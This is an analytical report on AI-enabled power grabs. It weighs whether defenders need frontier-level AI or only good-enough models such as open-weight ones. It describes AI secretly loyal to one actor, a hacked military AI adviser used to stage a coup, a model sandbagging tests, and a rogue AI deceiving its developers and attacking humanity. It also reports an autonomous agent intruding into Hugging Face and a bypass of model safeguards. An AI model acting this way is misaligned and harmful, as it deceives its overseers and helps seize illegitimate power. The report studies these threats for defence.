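# Do defenders need equal AI, or only good enough AI, to resist an AI-enabled power grab?

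## What defenders would use AI for, and the two meanings of "enough"

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group that relies on advanced AI. The target may be one state or something larger. In this report, the leader is the actor with the strongest AI, and the defenders are those who would resist: courts, legislatures, officials, soldiers, firms, journalists, citizens and other states. The defenders would have their own AI, most likely weaker than the leader's, and the dispute is over how much weaker it can be and still be good enough for them to resist.

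The most detailed account of how such a seizure might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought. *AI-Enabled Coups* uses the word "coup" broadly, to cover both military coups, in which officers use troops to overthrow a government, and executive coups, in which a sitting head of state strips away the courts, legislature and other checks on his power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies. Military and executive coups both need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalled a military government in Ghana that handed back power because discontent had spread so widely. Forethought is concerned because sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the people who refuse.

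The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. It acknowledges that such AI was far beyond the systems available when the report came out in April 2025. Its argument is about mechanisms, and its scenarios are hypothetical.

### Three risk factors

The mechanisms come down to three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

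An AI system has a singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person or small group. A soldier or civil servant may refuse an illegal order, but an AI system that a ministry has trained to put the head of state's instructions first will carry it out. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might well permit military robots that follow the commander-in-chief, because the Constitution was not written with robot armies in mind.

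A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one actor while appearing to serve its users. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company where AI systems have replaced the human researchers, since no employee would then witness the tampering. Each generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next, and a later one could end up in military equipment. People disagree about whether outsiders with weaker AI could find such a loyalty.

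Exclusive access means a few people hold capabilities nobody else has. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as training costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research for whoever automates it first, and as governments centralise development. It also expects access within each project to narrow to a few senior figures. It argues that rival actors could keep each other in check if everyone had the same capabilities.

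Exclusive access also makes it easier to plant loyalties in AI systems. A head of state could ask a superior AI strategic adviser how to get obedient systems past a reluctant legislature, and a chief executive could use superior research systems to hide a loyalty from auditors. Davidson told AXRP that a president with obedient military robots could stage a coup without such an adviser, but that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access would suffice without the robots.

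In one of Forethought's scenarios, a coup succeeds without robots. An army has come to rely on AI for strategic advice. It has several suppliers, but most personnel use the same adviser because it is the best. Some senior officials, including the few officers with clearance to use the most advanced cyber tools, decide that the civilian government is about to compromise national security. They hack the adviser, which then tells everyone in the armed forces at once that a coup has broad military support and is already settled. The plotters take the key government buildings and meet no serious opposition from within the military.

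### What defenders would want from AI

In that story, nobody noticed the tampering, the officers could not learn what their colleagues really thought, and hardly anyone consulted a second adviser. Defenders would use AI to address these failures by detecting an attempt, coordinating against it, and getting advice that the leader does not control.

Detecting a power grab can be routine work. In another Forethought scenario, a head of state secretly carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. The staff of a legislative committee might have one afternoon before the vote on that emergency order. With an AI model, they could check the order clause by clause against the statute it cites, list the powers that go beyond the statute, compare the order with earlier ones, and test the technical evidence that the attack came from abroad.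 Good lawyers and security analysts can do all of this, but perhaps not in an afternoon. Other signs of a power grab would be in purchase records, in logs of who is using how much computing power, or inside an AI model itself. Forethought wants developers to share information about who uses their systems, and for what, with several independent bodies, including legislators from all major parties, so that more people could notice these signs. Someone would then have to read that information, and the logs of a large AI workforce would be far too long for a human staff.

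Coordination matters because of how coups work. Davidson's account to AXRP draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's study of military coups. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. The plotters therefore mainly need to convince soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and count on nobody contradicting them. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can be enough if the rest do not know they are the majority, and asking around is dangerous.

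Defenders would use AI to reduce that ignorance. If a broadcast claims that every regional command has joined the coup, a newsroom could use a model to gather statements from bases, commanders and city governments, check them against earlier recordings and known contacts, and publish a running list of those who have refused. The list would help only if it reached people through a reliable channel and they acted on it.

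Advice is the use in which dependence on the leader does the most harm. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives an invented example. Two AI companies propose a merger that would give them 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it, and the advisers argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Most of those advisers are cut-down versions of the two companies' own models. Forethought suggests that a secretly loyal system might likewise give opponents of a coup deliberately misleading technical and strategic advice. A provincial governor ordered to put her police under a new national command would want to know whether the order is lawful, what she can do about it and what is likely to follow. She would want to ask a system that the author of the order cannot adjust, though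 that independence would not guarantee good advice.

Better AI for the defenders would not block every route to power. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, asked Davidson why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that defenders cannot install their own software on military robots that the government owns, and that an AI's recommendations carry no legal authority in an office whose formal powers belong to someone else's AI. Once obedient systems hold the weapons, a defender with equal AI may be no better off than one with weaker AI. The quality of the defenders' AI matters more earlier on, while officials are still deciding what to buy and whom it should obey, and it matters most where the leader's advantage is having better AI than everyone else.

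### Open-weight models

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let users send requests to their servers, so they can refuse a user, change the model at any time, or record what everyone asks. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall weights after release, and that users who run a model on their own machines need not send sensitive data to anyone.

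This is why people propose open weights as a safeguard against concentrated power. A newspaper that downloaded a model before a crisis would still have it during the crisis, no matter who then controlled the company that made it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, calls open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that a company controlling access to the frontier, the most capable AI in existence, will come to see itself as the technology's governor. Open models are already widespread. The repository Hugging Face holds two million of them, many small enough to run on a laptop, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*.

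Forethought relies on a different remedy, shared access. It says developers should offer strategic capabilities to the public where they can. Where they cannot, they should give auditors, legislators of several parties, journalists and others the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. This would put defenders level with the leader while it lasted, but Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Downloaded weights cannot be taken away like this, but they belong to a weaker model.

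Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent benchmarks, and Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about six months. These estimates are based on models that outsiders can test. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, so a leader inside such a company may be further ahead than the benchmarks suggest.

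Someone who can run a model without needing its developer's permission still depends on others. Moonshot, a Chinese company, recently released the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, so running it takes a rack of specialised servers or an account with a cloud company, which can close the account. According to Alexander, Chinese developers also make the best open models at present, so a defender who stops depending on an American company may end up trusting a Chinese one. Anyone who builds on an open model inherits its flaws, including any planted loyalty.

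Another objection to open weights concerns safety. Users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and those who do may be criminals seeking help with hacking or biological weapons. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open weights in July 2026. Alexander is neutral on open weights but doubts the practice will last, because he expects governments to ban it in a panic after the first serious harm. If he is right, releasing the models that defenders count on could become illegal for reasons unrelated to coups.

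### Lag and gap, threshold task and contest

A model that is "six months behind" has a six-month lag, meaning it reaches a given capability six months after the frontier does. Its gap is how much less capable it is than the frontier at any one moment. The lag and the gap can behave quite differently.

Two cars are waiting side by side at a traffic light. Both accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, but the second driver reacts two seconds late, so the second car passes every lamp post two seconds after the first. Four seconds after the first car sets off, it has covered 16 metres and the second car 4, a gap of 12 metres. After ten seconds the distances are 100 metres and 64, and the gap has grown to 36 metres, although the lag is still two seconds. If both cars had settled at the same steady speed, the gap would have stopped growing.

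Let C(t) be the frontier's capability at time t, and suppose the defenders' model lags it by m months. The defenders' capability is then D(t) = C(t − m), and the gap is C(t) − C(t − m). The gap stays constant if capability grows by the same amount every month and widens if growth speeds up. Which of these describes AI is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on the scale used to measure capability.

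How much a gap in AI capability harms the defenders depends on the kind of task they face. Some are threshold tasks, which succeed once capability passes a fixed level and gain little from more. Reading a bus timetable is one example. A child who has just learnt to read may get it wrong, but most adults get it right, and a professor of literature does no better than they do. Other tasks are contests, where the outcome depends on how one side's capability compares with the other's. In chess, a club player who plays equally well two weeks in a row can win the first game and lose the second because the second opponent is stronger.

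"Enough" has two meanings. In a threshold task, defenders have enough when their capability, D, reaches some level T, regardless of the leader's capability, C. In a contest, they have enough when C − D is small, and no value of D is safe by itself. A trailing model that keeps improving can pass T while falling further behind the frontier, so it may be enough for a threshold task but not for a contest.

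Defenders' tasks do not divide neatly into those that need equal AI and those that need only good enough AI. Good enough AI should be able to compare an emergency order with the statute it cites, provided the order means what it appears to mean. If the leader's AI has drafted the order to pass that check, the result depends on how the committee staff's AI compares with the leader's. Compiling a list of commanders who have refused to join a coup is simple unless someone forges refusals and endorsements. The law may clearly settle whether the order the governor received is lawful, but the leader can still choose how to respond if she disobeys.

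### The question and the two views

Defenders may need AI that roughly matches the leader's, or only AI good enough to detect an attempted power grab, help people coordinate against it and give advice the leader does not control. The answer depends on which of the decisive tasks are threshold tasks, where a fixed level of capability is enough, and which are contests, where the outcome depends on capability relative to the leader's.

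On the sufficiency view, defenders need a fixed level of AI capability, however far ahead the leader is. Its proponents think the decisive tasks only require reaching that level, so a good open-weight model can perform them even if it is some months behind.

On the relative-advantage view, defenders need AI roughly equal to the leader's, because the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' AI. Its proponents see the decisive tasks as contests in which the leader's stronger model can undo whatever the defenders' model achieves.

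## The case that a fixed level of capability is enough

People reach the sufficiency view from different starting points, among them computer security, the politics of open weights and doubts about superintelligence. Their reasoning fits together as one argument with four premises:

1. The tasks for which defenders most need AI are threshold tasks.
2. Checking is easier than devising, so a weaker system can check the work of a stronger one.
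3. Defenders start with the law, the institutions and the numbers. The leader has to overturn these, while the defenders only have to keep them.
4. A seizure of power needs many people to go along with it, so it fails once enough of them know what is happening and refuse.

If all four hold, defenders who can expose an attempt and organise a refusal will defeat it, however far ahead the leader's AI is.

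The claims about law and refusal are older than AI, and their strength depends on who leads the power grab. A company executive who plots against a state faces courts, police and an army that answer to somebody else. A head of state already commands much of this, so defenders hold only the offices that can lawfully oppose him. As Forethought warns, refusal also stops working once obedient robots can replace soldiers.

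An incident involving AI in July 2026 gives some support to the claims about threshold tasks and easy checking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts how an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried frontier models through commercial services, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Defenders with an open model worked out what an unreleased model had done. But nobody ran other models on the same records, so it is unknown how much GLM 5.2 contributed. The staff also held the logs, an advantage that defenders would lose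 against a leader who controls the logs and can edit them.

In some fields, checking an answer is easier than devising one. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone can multiply two given primes and compare the result. Likewise, a short program can check a long proof that software has no flaw of a certain kind. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on LessWrong, doubts that even proof-checking would be reliable against a superintelligence, which he expects to exploit bugs in the proof-checker or weaknesses in the minds of the people reading the proof. For weaker systems, the bigger difficulty is that few of the defenders' tasks come with a proof. For example, defenders can't calculate whether a general who says he opposes the coup is telling the truth.

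### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

The fullest version of the view comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, the leading AI deceives its developers, releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030, and sends drones after the survivors. The attacker is a rogue AI, so this is not a power grab in the sense used here, but the people under attack also have to defend themselves with weaker AI.

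Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He goes through the attacker's main tools and asks what would happen if both sides had AI.

On biological weapons, he relies on defenses that don't require outwitting an attacker. He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies in factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some lamps and filters.

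On hacking, he argues that in the short run an attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many bugs. In the long run, he expects such tools to be widely available, so software developers will run them before releasing their code and the attacker will find few bugs left. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

Persuasion is the area most relevant to this debate. Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that a superintelligent persuader would face a person plus a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf". He doubts everyone would have one in time, but thinks it may be enough if politicians, civil servants and some people inside companies do.

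He also argues that the defence does not have to defeat an attack completely, because a high chance of partial failure should discourage an attacker who already has a comfortable position to lose. This seems at least as true of human plotters, who can expect prison or worse if a coup half succeeds.

Buterin names three conditions for a fixed level of capability to be enough. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must be in charge of physical security. That AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once. And it must not control what people see and hear so completely that nobody prepares. A president who puts every police force under one command and takes over the broadcasters undermines the first and third conditions.

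He also concedes that defence is unrealistic where one actor "gets very far ahead without anyone else at least somewhat keeping up", and the analyser in his example is only slightly less capable than the persuader. The level he defends can therefore trail the frontier but has to move with it, which stops short of the pure sufficiency view.

### The dispute over six months

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered Buterin's essay passage by passage and agreed with much of it. He wrote that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, and that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could build the countermeasures quickly enough. He also agreed that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right.

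His main objection was that such a rival would probably not exist, because he expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors or squash them before the decisive moment. If a rival did survive, he thought a six-month lead "probably too big", since the stronger AI might find a strategy the weaker one had not considered, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need an AI that people could trust, and he expects making AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

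Buterin did not reply in the thread. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, did most of the arguing for his side. Davidson answered Kokotajlo that building physical infrastructure takes years, even for an AI trying to take over, so a six-month delay "seems fine". He also concluded that if a trailing AI can protect people, governments should not merge all AI development into a single project.

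Whether Davidson is right depends on the route to power. Suppose the leader's preparations take L months, the countermeasures take B months to build, and the defenders get the AI they need m months after the leader. The countermeasures are ready in time if m + B < L. If the leader needs two years to build a robot army and the lag is six months, the defenders have up to eighteen months to respond. If the leader only has to hack the AI adviser that an army already relies on, L may be a few weeks, and a six-month lag is too long unless the defenders used the AI they already had to harden that adviser beforehand. A fixed level of capability is thus more likely to protect against slow routes to power, or against fast ones that the defenders foresaw.

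Kokotajlo also asked where officials would find a version of Buterin's analyser they could trust. In his scenario, the only rival with comparable systems is a Chinese company whose AI is also deceptive, and American leaders would not trust it anyway. The concern about deceptive AI is weaker when the threat is a human plotter. A leader who relies on AI to seize power must have AI that does what he wants, so somebody must have learned how to make AI reliably obey. Defenders who learn the same methods could make a weaker model obey them. The problem of finding a supplier remains, because the leader could buy, merge with or outlaw the defenders' suppliers.

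Lukas Finnveden, who also writes for Forethought, suggested that several deceptive AIs might cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them could do better by informing on the others, and that people can make credible promises through legal institutions, which conspirators cannot. Finnveden thought this worth trying but unreliable, partly because people might become unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson agreed that advanced AIs would eventually be competent at making such deals, while humans might well not be. The point about informers is the more useful one for power grabs, because members of human plots can also defect, and a legislature that can offer them immunity doesn't need its own AI to do so.

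Buterin remarks that many officials already consult several AIs before deciding, but the advice they get is less independent than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. By the standard formula for averaging, k forecasters with equally correlated errors are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1) × 0.77) independent ones, so three models are equivalent to about 1.2 (the paper gives 1.3). Models that make the same forecasting errors may still disagree when somebody has tampered with one of them, so a second opinion may be more useful for detecting tampering than for improving a forecast.

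### Absolute capability and misuse

One argument in the debate over restricting AI models resembles the sufficiency view. Many of the dangers of misuse depend on what a model can do in absolute terms, regardless of the gap between open and closed models. A criminal who wants a hospital's records needs a model good enough to find one hole in its software. A better model elsewhere does not protect the hospital unless somebody uses it to find and fix the hole first. Proponents argue that, because restrictions probably delay the spread of advanced AI by only a few months, defenders should use those months to fix such holes.

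This argument is about misuse, where the attacker has the weaker AI, but in a power grab the attacker has the stronger one. Some of the reasoning still applies. If a criminal can use an open model to find a flaw in a program, the program's maintainer can use the same model to find it. Once the maintainer has removed the flaw, an attacker can't exploit it, however capable its AI is.

A lead at the frontier is reassuring in the misuse case, but not in a power grab. In the misuse case, responsible companies and governments hold the frontier model, and at worst they waste their few months' lead. In a power grab, the leader alone has the frontier model during those months. He can use it to look for flaws that no open model can yet find, and he needs only one in the right place. So absolute capability indicates how dangerous an attacker with a given model is, but not how good a model defenders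 need against an attacker who is ahead of them. That depends on whether the targets stay the same, as software does between updates, or change because the leader changes them.

### Ceilings near human skill

If some abilities have a ceiling and skilled people are already close to it, the leader's advantage in those abilities cannot matter much. Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction of this kind in their 2025 essay on AI as normal technology, and they restate it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect the same of persuading people to act against their own interest.

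Their reason is that forecasting differs from chess, where a machine gains by calculating far more positions than a person can. The computation behind a good political forecast is fairly simple, they argue, so a trained team with modest tools can get nearly all the achievable accuracy. Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the savannah had no reason to make people the best possible forecasters. They replied that they meant the limit of people using tools, not a biological limit, and that this limit shifts as better data, such as better polling, becomes available.

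In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander later tried to estimate how much forecasting can still improve. On his scale, an average person scores 0, the best unaided AI 20, the best specialised AI forecaster 30, professional human forecasters 35, and the best human team 40 to 50, while a perfect score is 100. He then guesses where the best possible AI would score, using three past advances for comparison. To show what the scores mean, he imagines a prediction market that gives an event a 50% chance when it is going to happen.

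| If the best possible AI surpassed the best humans by as much as... | Its score | Average probability it would give the event |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets surpassed simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| the elite team Samotsvety surpassed ordinary professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs surpassed human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander calls some of this napkin maths, and he gives about 70 to 30 odds that AI will go far beyond top humans rather than level off near them. Still, he estimates gains of only 4 to 12 percentage points, which seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor.

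But an average can make the advantage look smaller than it is. A well-calibrated forecaster might always give either 64% or 36% on questions like this. Its average estimate for the events that do happen would be about 54%, because it sometimes leans the wrong way, yet the outcome it favours would happen 64% of the time. That accuracy would be very valuable to a plotter choosing which general to approach first and on which day to move.

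Current evidence does not settle where the ceiling is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the human forecasting community had a Brier score of 0.084, and the best language model had 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Alexander's ranking also puts unaided models below the human crowd, but it puts specialised AI systems above it. A critic argues in the LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will.

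Even if the original prediction is right, two features limit its use to defenders. First, it concerns forecasts from data that everyone has, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data raises the ceiling. A government that reads its officers' messages can predict their behaviour better than any outsider can, and giving the outsider a stronger model would not close that gap. Second, the prediction about persuasion covers people acting against their own interest. A soldier who joins a coup because he thinks it has already won believes he is acting in his own interest. The plotters have to mislead him about the facts, and a limit on persuading people to act against their interest does not prevent that.

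Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reason to worry less about the frontier. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in the slow work of deploying it and in the institutions that allow or forbid its use. Improving the model does not remove those limits. This supports the view that good enough AI is sufficient for defenders, as long as the institutions hold. It also makes it important to look at what the leader's AI is allowed to do.

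### A floor, hardened systems and late releases

This view leads to three recommendations. Defenders should have a minimum level of AI capability that nobody can take away. Governments and companies should use the AI already available to strengthen the systems an attacker would target. And since defenders do not need frontier models, developers can release open models some time after the frontier ones, which limits misuse.

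Events in June 2026 show why defenders need guaranteed access to a fixed level of capability. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the handling of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding undiscovered software flaws. Anthropic first gave it only to a fixed group of critical infrastructure companies, then released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards. Within days the White House learned of a way around the safeguards and imposed export controls that covered every foreign national. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely because complying was too complex. The Center does not accuse the company of bad faith, and it allows that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right, but it worries that a government could use the same powers to discipline companies that displease it. The episode also shows that a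 White House order can lead to everyone losing access to a hosted frontier model within a week, even though the White House may be the office that defenders need to resist.

The Center argues for hardening because better AI does not remove the bottleneck in repairing software. Mythos finds flaws, but people still have to fix them, and existing patching processes often cannot keep up with the flaws already reported. Meanwhile, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the federal agency responsible for cyber defence. Money and staff for repairs might therefore protect a power grid or an election office more than a model six months newer would.

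Buterin also makes a political case for hardening. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he argues that free government thrives where defence is easy. Mountains protected Switzerland and the sea protected Britain, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He wants technology to make the rest of the world more like mountains. In his reply to "AI 2027" he calls this armouring the sheep rather than hunting down the wolves, and he warns that a powerful AI could take over any central authority strong enough to hunt every wolf. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because dressing everyone in body armour is not feasible. A power grab is awkward for both sides of this disagreement, since the police and the security services usually do the hunting, and the plotter may command them.

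### When a late release helps

A drawback of releasing a model late is that defenders go without it in the meantime. Commey's paper presents a welfare model of this trade-off and compares four policies: keeping the model behind the developer's controls, giving it to selected defenders first and to the public later, releasing the weights at once with safeguards, and releasing them at once with minimal restrictions. The second policy is the closest to a release that trails the frontier.

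While a developer withholds a model, other groups try to get it or a substitute by stealing it, copying it, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a competitor's release. Commey assumes each group succeeds at a rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having neither after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to a group, immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to what that group can expect to have at time t, so for a given q it adds most for the groups with the longest average wait.

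In the paper's baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. At a one-year horizon, immediate release adds 0.39q to the adversaries and 0.50q to the defenders. If the adversaries instead wait 5 years on average (λ = 0.2) and the defenders 0.67 (λ = 1.5), release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders. Whether these gains in capability make the world better depends on how each group uses them.

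A head start for selected defenders is worth something only if they put protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which the defenders finish and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a year's head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start could not do better than one in nine.

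A head start of 1.72 years followed by public release has the highest net benefit in the baseline, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Control tends to do best when misuse by ordinary criminals is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Commey stresses that the numbers are illustrative, and widening the range of assumptions raises control's share to 32.3%.

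The result changes when the adversary is the leader, because he already has the model and withholding it from the public does not delay him. In the formula for the head start, his λ is infinite, so the chance of protecting anything before he has the capability is zero. In Commey's similar case of a state that already holds an equivalent model, releasing the weights is better whenever the harm that defenders prevent, plus other benefits, exceeds the added misuse by enough to cover the one-time loss from a release that nobody can reverse. The remaining reason to delay release is misuse by everyone else, which is the reason the sufficiency view gives.

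Commey's model, however, cannot show that a trailing AI would be good enough. It treats access as all or nothing, so it leaves out defenders whose AI is only somewhat worse. It also assumes that relative capability matters, because harm in the model rises with the gap between the adversary's capability and the defenders', and rises faster as the gap widens. The model is more useful for deciding who should get an AI early. According to Commey, early access for a selected group can substitute for public access only if the group protects about as much as the public would, and about as quickly. Anthropic chose infrastructure companies for Mythos, which makes sense against hackers. Against a power grab, the early recipients would have to include legislators, courts and the press, and they would need staff who know how to use the AI before the public gets it.

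## The case that any lasting gap is dangerous

Commey's model assumes that an adversary does more harm the further it is ahead of the defenders. Supporters of the relative-advantage view assume the same about power grabs. They also doubt that defenders would know how far behind they were, or could stop the gap from growing. They make four claims:

1. Seizing power is a contest, because each side reacts to the other.
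2. The leader chooses the time and the ground. He can wait until his lead is greatest and attack wherever it counts for most.
3. Unreleased models hide the true gap. Defenders can compare their AI only with models that companies let them test, and the leader may have a better one.
4. A leader can spend an advantage on widening it. Better AI can do better AI research, and it can earn money for more computing power.

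If the first two claims are true, defenders cannot decide in advance what level of AI will be enough. If the leader can also hide and extend his lead, they cannot count on catching up in time.

Suppose a legislature's staff have an open model that can check any emergency order against the law. A leader whose AI predicts this check will not issue such an order, and may instead spread the same powers over forty procurement contracts and a reorganisation of the payroll office. The staff's model could read all of those documents, but nobody asks it to because nobody has realised they are connected. The better the leader's AI, the more likely he is to find a plan that the staff won't think to check.

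The leader is less free to choose when to act than he seems. Elections and retirements set deadlines, each month of preparation gives a conspirator another chance to reveal the plot, and his lead loses value every week if rivals are catching up. Waiting helps him only if his lead is growing, so much of the argument depends on whether he can widen it.

### The hidden part of the gap

Forethought's argument about exclusive access explains how a gap might become large and invisible. Forethought expects the months between a model's first internal use and its release to matter far more once AI systems do AI research, because such a delay "could represent an enormous capabilities gap". It also expects the delays to lengthen as companies and governments worry more about safety and security.

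Forethought estimates that by 2030 one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of its AI, if AI systems by then achieve as much per unit of computing power as the human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. Forethought thinks a single project's AI could then contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A project whose AI fell well short of the brain's efficiency would have a much smaller workforce.

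The leading project could also extend its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging its competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. A government that merged all AI development into one project might stay ahead for many years.

A large lead also removes the usual checks. Companies with similar AI can use it to monitor one another's systems. If one company is far ahead, it may be the only one with the expertise to vet its products, and an army that wants the best AI will buy from it anyway. The AI systems that design the army's equipment might then use the same software in most of it, so a few flaws would leave most of the army's robots vulnerable to a hacker.

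In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, replaces all its employees and makes years of technological progress in months. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which neutralise the main military and government officials. The government has the law on its side but acts too late. However, factories are hard to hide, and Forethought recommends close oversight of any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons. A government that had insisted on this early might not have needed better AI than the company's.

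AI capabilities are easier to hide than factories. An executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use of the best model by saying it made him more productive. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

Outsiders depend on AI companies to disclose how capable their unreleased models are. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, this was the first time an AI company had publicly said it was limiting its internal use of a model. OpenAI chose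 to tell the public that it had a more capable model, but someone who planned to use such a model to seize power would keep it secret.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Many people think such a lead could arise only if one project's AI suddenly improved beyond all others. They expect a "soft takeoff" instead, in which progress is fast but continuous and shared by many projects, so rivals slightly behind the leader can combine against it.

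Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a soft takeoff might not prevent it. He borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With d = 400 this is about 0.91. Only the difference between the ratings appears in the formula. If both players improve by 1,000 points, the odds stay the same. Someone who thinks of power in Elo terms has therefore already assumed that it is a contest.

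Kokotajlo applied the ratings to countries at war. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country conquered the world of its own time because none got 30 years ahead of its main rivals.

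He then supposed that AI will make progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about four months and three years. He imagined the leading project six months ahead and compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but his own factors give 5 to 50 years. Six months would be worth at least 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

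In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can use all public discoveries plus those it has kept secret, so the project with the largest secret store stays ahead even if it invents less than everyone else combined. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because the institutions that keep the secrets would still be made up of people. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. On these assumptions, he gave at least a 30% chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. His concern was an AI that its makers could not control; he did not expect a human group to use the advantage to take over the world.

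Kokotajlo had used AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of the speed-up. Christiano replied that a company that keeps its discoveries secret should fall behind, because companies that sell their technology can spend the income on computing power and research. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need to account for a large part of the world's spending, and by then it would look more like a coalition of states. But Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily.

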